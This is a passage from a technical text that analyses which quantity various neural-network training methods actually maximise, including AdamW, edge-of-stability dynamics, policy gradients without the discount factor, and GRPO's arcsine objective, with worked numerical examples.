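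Suppose that after a certain phrase the corpus has "mat" three times out of four and "floor" the fourth time. A model that gives "mat" a probability of p and "floor" a probability of 1 − p has an average loss of −0.75 ln p − 0.25 ln(1 − p). This loss is 0.65 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.56, at p = 0.75. Pretraining therefore favours matching the frequencies in the corpus over always predicting the most common word.

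In pretraining, the corpus stays the same whatever the model predicts, and each gradient step uses a random batch of passages chosen independently of the model. Pretraining is therefore a case of the fixed loss discussed earlier, so ψ = −L ranks all models and the ecological conditions hold trivially. If the trainer plans in advance to add more mathematics near the end, ψ changes when the mixture does but stays fixed within each stage.

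So much for the scores. Whether training actually raises −L also depends on the optimiser, and real optimisers complicate matters in several ways.

### Steps of finite length

A gradient step uses the slope at its starting point for the whole step, even though the slope changes along the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the effect. If a model moved continuously down the slope of L for a time η, it would arrive at approximately

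θ − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. A single step with learning rate η goes to θ − η∇L, without the last term. To make the continuous path arrive at the same place, we can add a term to the loss whose gradient is (η/2)H∇L. That term is (η/4)|∇L|², so the steps follow the modified loss

L̃ = L + (η/4)|∇L|²

more closely than they follow L.

With loss L = θ²/2 and step size η = 0.1, each gradient descent step multiplies θ by 0.9. Continuous descent on a loss with gradient kθ would multiply θ by e^(−0.1k) in the same time, so matching the discrete step requires k = −10 ln 0.9 ≈ 1.054. The original loss has k = 1. The modified loss, 0.525θ², has k = 1.05, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 1 and 1.054.

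With one parameter, L and L̃ give the same ranking of these models, but with two parameters the rankings can differ. For example, if L = (x² + 4y²)/2 and the learning rate is the same, then L̃ = 0.525x² + 2.4y². The point (0, 1) has a lower L than (2.1, 0) (2.00 against 2.21) but a higher L̃ (2.40 against 2.32).

The negative of the stated loss still rises at every step if the steps are short enough for the curvature. The modified loss describes the path of training more accurately, which matters when there are many equally good minima. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b, so that any pair with the right product fits the data perfectly. Larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller parameters. The extra term is zero at all of these solutions, so it affects which one training reaches only by changing the path. *On the Origin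 of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends this kind of analysis to random batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, 2023) extends it to Adam.

### The edge of stability

The modified loss works only for moderate steps. In a valley with cross-section Sx²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. When S is above 2/η, the model overshoots the minimum by more each time, as in the earlier example of a learning rate set too high.

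Neural networks often train right at this threshold. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) describes this behaviour when each step uses the whole dataset. The sharpness S, the largest curvature in any direction, tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. The model then oscillates across the valley, and the loss goes up. Soon the sharpness drops, the oscillation dies down, and the process repeats. Over longer periods, the loss still falls.

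The drop in sharpness comes from a small term in the slope. At a distance x from the valley floor, the slope differs from its value on the floor by a term proportional to x and a smaller term, ½x²∇S. The first term changes sign when the model crosses the valley floor, so it averages out. The second keeps the same sign, so oscillation steadily pushes the model towards lower sharpness.

Cohen and colleagues average out the oscillation to get a smooth path, the central flow. When the model oscillates in just one direction, the flow is

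dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The sharpness stays at the threshold, so σ² must be just large enough to cancel the rise in sharpness that ∇L alone would cause. The flow therefore follows only the part of −∇L that is perpendicular to ∇S, and the loss along it changes at the rate

dL/dt = −η(|∇L|² − (∇L·∇S)²/|∇S|²).

This is never positive, because the part of a vector along one direction cannot be longer than the whole vector, so −L still never falls on the smoothed path. The learning rate acts like a constraint in the ecologists' sense, since it limits training to models with a sharpness of at most 2/η but does not change how those models rank. Oscillation makes the loss in the training log about σ²/η higher than the loss on the smoothed path.

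The derivation of the central flow is informal, but Cohen and colleagues found that the flow predicted the paths of six kinds of network on small image and sorting tasks. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss failed at the edge of stability. The central flow was less accurate at high learning rates, and often less accurate with cross-entropy, the −ln p loss that language models use.

Adaptive optimisers are harder to analyse. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each slope by the root of a running average of its square. Cohen and colleagues also studied a simpler version with one step size for all parameters. At the edge of stability, its smoothed path is

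dθ/dt = −(2/S)(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² now also depends on how long a memory the running average has. With no memory, σ² is approximately η²/4 everywhere. The right-hand side is then a positive multiple of the gradient of −(L + η²S/8), so training maximises a mixture of low loss and low sharpness and may accept a higher loss to reduce sharpness. With unlimited memory, the method becomes ordinary gradient descent, and the smoothed path again raises −L. In between, σ² varies from place to place, and Cohen and colleagues note that the flow does not immediately suggest any quantity that always improves.

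Language models train at this edge, though not all the time. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for directions that curve downwards, and simulated training on it at various learning rates. In many cases the simulation diverged at a learning rate only slightly above the one in use, which indicates that the model was training at the edge. They did not find this with small batches or after large enough cuts to the learning rate. Most of the runs lowered the learning rate near the end, so a run may spend much of its time at the edge but finish in the stable regime, where short steps lower the loss directly.

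### Weight decay in AdamW

Those runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every parameter by a small fraction ηλ at each step. This is called decoupled weight decay because the shrinking bypasses Adam's rescaling of the slopes. Adding it to plain gradient descent would change the update to −η(∇L + λθ). *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) points out that this is exactly gradient descent on a penalised loss, here L + λ|θ|²/2. Training then maximises minus the penalised loss instead of minus L.

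AdamW behaves differently because Adam's rescaling turns a parameter's steady slope into approximately +1 or −1, however large or small the slope is. Weight decay pulls the parameter towards zero with a strength of λ|θ|, which balances the rescaled slope when |θ| = 1/λ. If λ = 0.1, decay stops a parameter from going beyond ±10 but does not move a minimum that lies within that range. The table shows where the two methods settle for the loss (θ − c)²/2.

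| Value c that minimises the loss | Plain descent with decay | AdamW with steady slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 20 | 18.18 | 10 |

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a general version for training on the whole dataset at each step. If AdamW converges, the point it reaches satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising L with every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, that point has the lowest loss within those limits. The theorem requires that Adam's average of the slopes has no longer a memory than its average of their squares, and that the learning rate never increases and does not shrink too fast. So training that converges does optimise the stated loss, within limits set by λ.

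But AdamW may never settle. Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, proved that a smooth version of the optimiser with a small, fixed λ converges if the loss has isolated critical points (points where its slope is zero) with at most one flat direction, meaning a direction without curvature. With two flat directions, it can keep moving for ever, even on a convex loss with a single minimum. The loss slopes very little in the flat plane around the minimum, so the balance between decay and rescaling has more effect on the path. The rescaling depends on how much the slopes vary between batches, which can differ from place to place, and the resulting pull need not be the gradient of any function. Wang and Ning built their example for the purpose, and the path stays closer to the minimum as λ shrinks, but the example rules out a general guarantee that AdamW comes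 to rest. They also report that Su, Chen and Liu found an implicit objective for AdamW without batch noise. Its stationary points are exactly the optimiser's resting points, but some of its minima are unstable, so training moves away from them.

Batch noise can also change which quantity Adam optimises. In the extreme case, an Adam without memory moves each parameter up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of its slope in the current batch. Suppose three examples have the losses (θ − 0)²/2, (θ − 0)²/2 and (θ − 9)²/2, and each batch contains one of them. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 3. But between 0 and 9, two batches in three push θ down and the third pushes it up by the same amount, so θ moves towards the median, 0. Training then minimises the sum of the absolute distances to the targets 0, 0 and 9 instead of the stated loss. Real Adam has a long memory, which keeps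 its rescaling much the same from batch to batch. This greatly reduces the effect but doesn't remove it for every sequence of data. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) constructs linear losses for any fixed memory settings. On these losses, AdamW, confined to the range from −4 to −2, ends at −2 when the best fixed choice is −4.

### Uneven gradient noise

Even without rescaling, random batches can produce cycles. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) examines where training spends its time once the loss has levelled off and only batch noise keeps the parameters moving. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, training visits low-loss points most often, and it visits points with equal loss equally often. If the noise is uneven, how often training visits a point depends on a different function, Φ, and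 the parameters also tend to circulate.

Suppose L = (x² + 3y²)/2 and the noise is equally strong in x and y but has a correlation of 0.5 between them. A standard calculation gives

Φ = 0.62x² − 0.92xy + 1.85y².

The points (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have the same loss, 0.875, but Φ is 0.62 at the first and 1.54 at the second, so training visits the first more often. Noise also makes training drift clockwise around the minimum on average. This differs from an ecological rock-paper-scissors cycle because −L still ranks all models and the average step from any point still follows −∇L.

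Chaudhari and Soatto find a quantity that keeps falling until the distribution of possible training paths reaches a steady state. It is the average of Φ over that distribution minus η/(2b) times the distribution's entropy (a measure of how spread out it is), where b is the batch size. But neither L nor Φ falls throughout a single run.

Their general argument assumes that the circulating force neither gathers paths together nor spreads them apart. In small image networks, they found that the noise was very uneven and confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. They also trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and found slow oscillations in the parameters that random noise alone would not produce. They acknowledge that practical training makes far fewer passes, so it may never reach the steady state. *Deep Learning Theory through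 the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) still describe circulating currents as a feature of this kind of training. The noise matters less as η/b shrinks, so lowering the learning rate at the end of a run weakens the noise's effect.

### Weighting examples by their loss

So far, the data have not responded to the model. Now suppose the trainer weights each example by its share of the total loss, L_i/ΣL_j, recalculated at every step. As the model masters some examples, the weight shifts to the others, so there is real feedback. The update direction is

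−Σ(L_i/ΣL_j)∇L_i = (1/ΣL_j) · ∇(−½ΣL_i²).

The update is a positive multiple of the gradient of ψ = −½ΣL_i², so training is ranked. Giving every variant θ′ the score ψ(θ′) divided by the current model's total loss would produce the same update. That total depends on the current model and rescales all variants' scores by the same factor.

When each example is weighted in proportion to its loss, training maximises −½ΣL_i² instead of minus the average loss. In the example with "mat" and "floor", equal weights lead the model to give "mat" a probability of 0.75. With weights proportional to loss, the rare "floor" counts for more, and the probability of "mat" settles at 0.61. If the trainer switches to these weights once the model has reached 0.75, ½ΣL_i² over the four examples falls from 1.09 to 0.81, but the average loss rises from 0.56 to 0.61, so a trainer who watched only the average loss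 would think the model was getting worse.

This ranking holds for small steps but not for large jumps with the example weights frozen. Suppose one model has losses of 1 and 3 on two examples, and another has 3 and 1. Under the first model's example weights, ¼ and ¾, the first model has a weighted loss of 2.5 and the second has 1.5. The second model's weights, ¾ and ¼, reverse the result, so each model can displace the other and sign antisymmetry fails.

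More generally, if each example's weight is a positive function g of its own loss, divided by a shared total, training maximises −ΣG(L_i), where G is the integral of g. Published methods come close to this form. *DataFlex* (2026) describes work by Sow and colleagues that gives high-loss samples more weight in language model training. A method in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) weights whole domains, such as mathematics, and gives high-loss domains less weight, in proportion to one divided by the square root of the domain's loss. If those weights followed the current losses exactly, training would maximise minus the sum of the square roots of the domain losses, each multiplied by the domain's share of the data. The weights follow running averages instead, so training maximises this quantity only approximately.

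The result can fail if an example's weight depends on the losses of other examples. Suppose three examples have losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ and weights L₂, L₃ and L₁, and the model can change the three losses independently. If F is the update with the losses as coordinates, then F · curl F = −(L₁ + L₂ + L₃). The Frobenius condition requires this to be zero, so the update is not a multiple of any gradient.

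### When model outputs enter the dataset

A corpus that contains text from earlier models is still fixed during a run. If each new model trains on web text that includes its predecessor's output, the loss function is fixed within each run but changes from one run to the next. A ranking by one run's loss then doesn't carry over to the whole series.

The dataset is no longer fixed within a run when the model's own outputs enter it. Suppose a fraction a of the training text comes from the current model, without any selection. The current model is already the best predictor of its own outputs on average, so the average slope on that part of the data is zero, and the average update is 1 − a times what it would be on the original corpus alone. Small steps still raise −L on the original corpus, but more slowly.

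Large jumps work less well. Let a = 0.9, and suppose the current model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5. "Mat" then makes up 52.5% of the training data. On these data, a variant with the ideal probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.81, against 0.69 for the current model. If the variant were the current model, the training data would change, and its loss would be 0.56, against 0.69 for the other model. So whichever model comes first stays in place.

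Selection changes the small steps too. Suppose a filter keeps each output y with probability k(y), perhaps because people repost only the text they like. Let A be the overall fraction that the filter keeps, which is the sum of p(y)k(y) over all outputs, where p(y) is the model's probability of producing y. The average slope from the kept outputs is then

Σp(y)k(y)∇ln p(y) / A = ∇A/A = ∇ln A.

If a fraction a of the data consists of the model's own outputs that passed a filter, training in small steps maximises −(1 − a)L + a ln A, where L is the loss on the rest of the data and A is the rate at which the model's outputs pass the filter. Training maximises the same quantity throughout as long as the filter doesn't change. If all of the data are filtered outputs, only the pass rate remains in the formula, and the filter acts as a reward.

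## On-policy reinforcement learning with a fixed reward

Training a model only on its own filtered outputs is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. In the general case, a policy acts in a task world, such as a game or a simulated building. In each state, it picks an action, which brings a reward and leads to the next state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training is on-policy if the trainer calculates each update from episodes produced by the current policy.

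The data therefore depend on the policy. A robot that learns to turn left at the first junction stops collecting data about the corridor on the right. This feedback could destroy a ranking, but it doesn't if the task world and the reward stay fixed.

### Why the expected return is a fixed function

The expected return J(θ) is the average return of a policy with parameters θ. To measure it for a variant with parameters θ′, we would run the variant, which would visit its own states rather than the current policy's. The variant's expected return therefore depends on the variant, the task world and the reward, but not on the current policy. As with a fixed loss, the invasion score is the difference J(θ′) − J(θ), and J ranks all policies.

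In practice, a trainer has episodes from the current policy only. Two results explain why these are enough for small steps. Both use the advantage A(s, a), which is how much the expected return from state s improves if the policy takes action a there instead of choosing in its usual way. They also allow for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward at step t count γᵗ times as much as one at the start. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, states that

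J(θ′) − J(θ) = E_θ′[Σₜ γᵗ A_θ(sₜ, aₜ)],

where E_θ′ is the average over the variant's episodes. The improvement is the sum of the current policy's advantages along the variant's path.

In a world with two states, a policy moves from the first state to the second with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it takes an action with probability q that earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, the expected return is J = pq. If the current policy has p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, its expected return is 0.1. A variant with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6 has an expected return of 0.48. The variant's average advantage over the current policy is 0.06 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. It reaches the second state 80% of the time, so that state contributes 0.32. The total is 0.38, which equals the difference between 0.48 and 0.1.

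For a tiny change, we can replace the variant's visits with the current policy's. A policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero in every state, so a small shift in visits multiplies something close to zero. This gives the policy gradient theorem,

∇J(θ) = E_θ[Σₜ γᵗ A_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ln π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)],

where π_θ(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The formula contains no derivative of the visits, so the trainer can estimate it from the current policy's episodes alone.

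The replacement fails when the policy changes a lot. Suppose one policy has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and another has p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. Both have an expected return of 0.09. If we score each with the other's visits and advantages, each appears to beat the other by 0.64, so sign antisymmetry fails. A trainer who reuses old episodes for too long can run into this problem even though J itself is a valid ranking.

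J can also have local peaks. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that J need not be concave (shaped like a single hill). They also prove that gradient ascent still reaches the best policy if every action in every state has its own parameter and the starting states cover the whole task world. This guarantee does not apply to neural networks, because they share parameters between states.

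### The missing discount factor

Rewards long after an action are a noisy guide to whether the action was good. Most implementations therefore set γ a little below 1 and discount later rewards when they calculate an advantage. The policy gradient theorem also has a factor γᵗ in front of the advantage, and most implementations leave it out. Their average update is

F(θ) = E_θ[Σₜ A_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ln π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)],

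with γ only inside A. Restoring the factor would be costly in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, step 500 would count less than 1% as much as the first step. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, describe earlier experiments in which the popular algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) sometimes did better without the factor than with it.

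What does the shortened update maximise? Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that in general it is not the gradient of any function. They first rewrite it as

F(θ) = Σₛ d(s) ∇V(s),

where V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits. These weights depend on the policy, but the update does not differentiate them. The cross-derivatives of F therefore contain terms of the form (∂d/∂θᵢ)(∂V/∂θⱼ), which change when i and j trade places.

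Their counterexample is the two-state world above, with one parameter for p and another for q. If p′ and q′ are the derivatives of p and q with respect to their own parameters, the update is

F = (γp′q, pq′).

Its cross-derivatives are γp′q′ and p′q′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

Nota and Thomas also surveyed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a widely used software library. All eight drop the factor in both their published pseudocode and their implementations. Only one of the eight original papers pointed this out, and three made false claims about the update, including one that said it optimises the average reward.

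The update can even lead to the worst available policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, a single parameter sets the probability of action 1 in every state. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first state and eventually leads to a reward of 100. In the second state, action 2 has a larger immediate advantage than action 1 has in the first. With γ = 0, the update counts only immediate rewards, and because it omits the outer factor, it gives the second state full weight. Training therefore moves towards always taking action 2, which gives the lowest possible return with or without discounting. They chose γ = 0 for simplicity, and say that similar examples are possible in long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher.

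### A maximised quantity in the two-state world

Nota and Thomas stop at the derivative test, which a field can fail and still maximise something. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, applies the Frobenius idea to their counterexample. Taking out a factor of pq gives

F = (γp′q, pq′) = pq · (γp′/p, q′/q) = pq · ∇(γ ln p + ln q).

Since pq is positive, training is ranked, and it maximises γ ln p + ln q, or equivalently p^γ · q. The true return is pq, so the missing factor gives too little weight to reaching the second state.

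The difference matters when one parameter controls both states. Suppose the policy can't tell the states apart, and the action that leads onwards from the first state is wrong in the second. Then q = 1 − p. The return p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, but p^γ(1 − p) peaks when p = γ/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.5, training settles at p = 1/3 and a return of 0.22. With γ = 0, it drives p and the return towards zero.

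Training in the worst-policy example also maximises a quantity, because any continuous update of a single parameter is the slope of some function. In this example, the function increases with the probability of action 2. A training run can therefore maximise a quantity and still produce the policy with the lowest return.

### Where the ranking breaks down

The same calculation works for a longer corridor with a single reward at the end. With three states, training maximises p^(γ²) · q^γ · r. The next example, also not from the literature, shows that a choice between two routes is enough to break the ranking.

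Suppose the policy enters a left room with probability p and a right room otherwise, then earns a reward of 1 with probability q in the left room or r in the right. With p, q and r as coordinates, the usual update is

F = (γ(q − r), p, 1 − p),

and F · curl F = 1 − γ. The Frobenius condition therefore fails for every γ below 1, so the update is not a multiple of any gradient. If p, q and r have separate parameters, q and r can only rise, so q + r is an ascent function and training is still ascending.

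Shared parameters can take away the ascent function as well. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and its behaviour depends only on the angle φ of the point they define around the origin:

p = 0.5 + 0.4 cos φ,
q = 0.5 + 0.4 sin φ − 0.12 sin 2φ,
r = 0.5 − 0.4 sin φ − 0.12 sin 2φ.

| Angle φ | Chance of left room, p | Success in left room, q | Success in right room, r | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
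| 0° | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 135° | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 180° | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

From 180° to 360° the rooms swap roles and the returns repeat. Following the true gradient would take the policy to 45° or 225°, where it would stop. With γ = 0.5, the usual update has a slope of 0.08 toward increasing φ at every angle, so training cycles forever. The update gives full weight to better performance inside the rooms but only half weight to the loss from choosing the worse room, so the total over a lap is positive. Replacing 0.12 with 0.08(1 + γ) gives a similar loop for any γ below 1, with a slope of 0.16(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the loop is 50 times slower than at 0.5.

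### What remains of the guarantee

Such loops can't occur without shared parameters. The missing factor then only changes each state's learning rate, and the discounted return still rises if the steps are small. Wang and colleagues prove that this training reaches the best discounted return if episodes can start in any state. For policies with shared parameters, they show under smoothness assumptions that training keeps coming back to points where the discounted return is nearly flat, with a squared slope of at most a multiple of (1 − γ)².

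In *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, Nota (2022) found that the update differs from the gradient of the undiscounted return by at most a constant times 1 − γ. The constant can be large in long tasks, so a γ of 0.99 does not by itself guarantee a small error. If the trainer raises γ towards 1 at least as fast as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, and the learning rate doesn't shrink too quickly or slowly, the undiscounted return converges and its gradient goes to zero. A run with a fixed γ does not meet these conditions.

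Many of these algorithms also have a critic, a second model that predicts the return from each state. Temporal-difference learning, a common way to train the critic, moves each prediction towards the reward just received plus γ times the prediction for the next state. It treats that target as fixed, although the target depends partly on the critic's own parameters. Nota and Thomas note that this is not a gradient method either, but that it converges to a single point close to the best one when the data is on-policy and the predictions are linear in the parameters.

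A ring of three states without rewards shows which grade this is. All the correct predictions are zero, and if the critic visits each state equally often, its update is proportional to

F = (γV₂ − V₁, γV₃ − V₂, γV₁ − V₃).

Here F · curl F = γ(1 − γ)(V₁ + V₂ + V₃), which is usually nonzero, so the update is not ranked. But V₁² + V₂² + V₃² shrinks along every path, so training is ascending.

### Group-relative rewards in language models

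Reinforcement learning also trains language models to solve problems with checkable answers. The problem is the prompt, and we can treat the whole response as one action. A checker gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy doesn't influence which prompt comes next, and the setup doesn't need a discount. Feedback enters through how the trainer calculates advantages.

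The company DeepSeek introduced a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in 2024. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. In the notation of Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, response i with reward Rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

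where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65. If seven are right, each has an advantage of only 0.38. The credit for an answer thus depends on the policy's other answers.

Subtracting the mean does not change the objective. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, note that in a group of G responses it only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, and that leaving a response's own reward out of the mean removes even this effect. Dividing by σ does change the objective, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The division affects only the speed of training when there is one prompt, but with several it changes how much each prompt counts.

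Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what GRPO maximises when rewards are right-or-wrong. If p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). In large groups, GRPO therefore multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so training maximises the average of arcsin √p over the prompts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves this independently. This works the same way as weighting supervised examples by their own loss, because each prompt's weight depends only on the policy's success on that prompt.

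Other methods maximise other functions of p. REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992, maximises the average of p. Rejection sampling keeps only the right answers and trains on them as supervised examples. It maximises the average of ln p if the trainer keeps sampling until there is a set number of right answers, and comes close to doing so with a fixed number of samples per prompt.

The choice matters when a change helps one prompt and harms another. Suppose a small parameter change raises the success rate on one prompt from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowers it on another from 0.5 to 0.47. The table shows each change in success rate multiplied by the prompt's current weight, using Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups where needed.

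| Method | Gain on first prompt | Loss on second prompt | Favours the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.020 | 0.030 | No |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.049 | 0.056 | No |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.065 | 0.058 | Yes |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.092 | 0.060 | Yes |
| Rejection sampling | 0.400 | 0.060 | Yes |

GRPO with very large groups favours the change even though it lowers the average success rate by half a percentage point. Group size matters because estimates of σ from small groups are poor. With groups of two, GRPO maximises the average success rate, as REINFORCE does.

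Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself, and point out that all of them have the same maximum if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly. Conflicts between prompts may also be rare for much of a run. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gradients of different prompts were nearly at right angles, so improving performance on one prompt hardly affected the others. The weights then mainly change how fast the model learns each prompt. In their experiments, dividing by σ helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion. The gradients overlapped more late in training, when trade-offs like the one in the table become more likely.

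### Graded rewards

The argument for GRPO depends on σ being a function of the success rate. If a judge scores responses on a scale, two policies can have the same mean score but different standard deviations. With one prompt and large groups, training still maximises the mean score, because 1/σ only scales the gradient by a positive factor. With several prompts, there may be no quantity that training maximises.

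Suppose the policy trains on two prompts, an essay scored between 0 and 1 and an arithmetic problem marked right or wrong. Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its essay scores, and let h = 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability that it answers the arithmetic problem correctly. In the coordinates (m, σ, h), the update is F = (1/σ, 0, 1), so F · curl F = 1/σ². The Frobenius condition requires this to be zero, so it fails everywhere.

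The table shows a cycle that can result. Each row gives the invasion score of the next model in the list, with A following D.

| Current model | Mean essay score | Standard deviation | Success rate on the sum | Score of next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.31 | +0.14 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 | +0.02 |

From A to B, the essays improve while their scores are close together, so the improvement is weighted heavily and outweighs a large loss on the sum. From C to D, the essays get worse by the same amount, but their scores are spread out, so the decline is weighted only a quarter as much. Each model beats the one before it, and training returns to A. Small steps along the path between these models also have positive scores, so a policy whose shared parameters confined it to this loop would keep going around it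 forever.

*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) also concludes that GRPO has no overall objective when rewards are graded, and traces this to unequal cross-derivatives. As in the two-state world, unequal cross-derivatives don't rule out a function that training maximises. Take a single prompt with three possible scores and groups of two, where the better response has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. If b is the probability of the middle score and c that of the top score, the update is (1 − c, 1 + b) in those coordinates. Its cross-derivatives are −1 and 1, but training maximises (1 + b)/(1 − c). With four possible scores, F · curl F = 2, and no such function exists even for a single prompt.

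*ODRPO* addresses this by splitting a score from 1 to 10 into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response scored at least 7. It calculates a GRPO advantage for each question and adds up the advantages. Each question has its own success rate, so training maximises the sum of the arcsine terms, which restores the ranking. Patel and colleagues also tried two ways of weighting the questions. The first weight depends only on the question's own success rate, which preserves the ranking. The second also depends on the group's median score, so the argument for a ranking no longer applies. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the second weighting did slightly better on average over three benchmarks (0.481, against 0.475 for the first and 0.469 for ordinary GRPO).

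### Dividing by the length of the response

Some methods, including the original GRPO, also divide each response's contribution by its length. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) shows that this can lower the success rate even with right-or-wrong rewards. In one example, the policy succeeds after a single step with probability 0.1, succeeds after 100 steps with probability 0.8, and fails after 100 steps with probability 0.1. The short success receives 100 times the weight of a long one. Training then raises the short success's probability so much at the expense of long successes that failures become more common.

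Training in this example still maximises a quantity, 99y − ln x, where x is the probability of failure and y is the probability of a short success. Schwab's update is a positive multiple of this quantity's gradient. Early in training, the quantity can rise even as failures become more common, because short successes also become more common. If both failures and successes can be short or long, the Frobenius condition fails, and the update is no longer a positive multiple of any function's gradient.

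The trainer can avoid the problem by replacing the average-reward baseline with an average that weights each response's reward in inverse proportion to the response's length. Schwab proves that the update is then a positive multiple of the gradient of that weighted average. Training is ranked, but it maximises a quantity that favours short successes over long ones.

### Stale data and clipping

Generating responses is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the batch comes from an older policy. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under the older policy. They also clip the ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving a response's probability past that range in the favoured direction doesn't increase the objective further.

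Clipping can change whether a trade-off between prompts counts as a net gain. Suppose the first prompt has one right answer, and the probability of that answer rises from 0.05 to 0.07. The ratio is 1.4, but clipping caps it at 1.2. With very large groups, this cuts the gain from 0.092 to 0.048, which is less than the loss of 0.060 on the second prompt. If the trainer makes the same change in two halves and generates fresh responses in between, neither half exceeds the limit. The gains are then 0.046 and 0.042, each larger than the loss of 0.030 in the same half.

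Whether GRPO favours the change therefore depends on the refresh schedule, so no function of the current parameters alone can predict the outcome. The older policy is part of the training environment, and it lags behind the current policy. The first step on each new batch is unaffected, because all the ratios are then 1. A trainer who generates new responses often and takes few steps on each batch stays close to the on-policy case.

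### Filtering prompts

If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and σ is zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that implementations usually skip such prompts. This doesn't change what training maximises, since those prompts would have contributed nothing. If the trainer replaces them with other prompts until the batch is full, the average update is divided by the fraction of groups with mixed results. That fraction is the same for every prompt, so the replacement changes only the speed of training.

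Trainers can also drop prompts that the policy has nearly mastered, such as those with a current success rate above 0.9. Each prompt's weight still depends only on its own success rate, so training remains ranked. But the maximised quantity is flat above 0.9, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 does not lower it, and the policy may get worse at easy prompts until they re-enter the batch.

The ranking can fail if the filter compares prompts with one another. Suppose the trainer always picks the prompt with a success rate closest to one half, because the rewards for its responses vary most. Let policy X have success rates of 0.32 and 0.67 on two prompts, and policy Y 0.30 and 0.72. When X is the current policy, the trainer picks the second prompt, on which Y is better. When Y is the current policy, the trainer picks the first, on which X is better. Neither policy therefore ranks consistently above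 the other, even though the reward for every answer stays the same.

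## Adversarial training

Adversarial training gives the model an opponent that learns to make the model's score worse. In the generative adversarial networks (GANs) described earlier, the model is the generator, and its opponent is the discriminator, which keeps learning to spot the generator's latest fakes. Robust classification trains a classifier to resist slight tampering with its input. An adversary changes each training image, within set limits, to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible, and the classifier then trains on the changed image.

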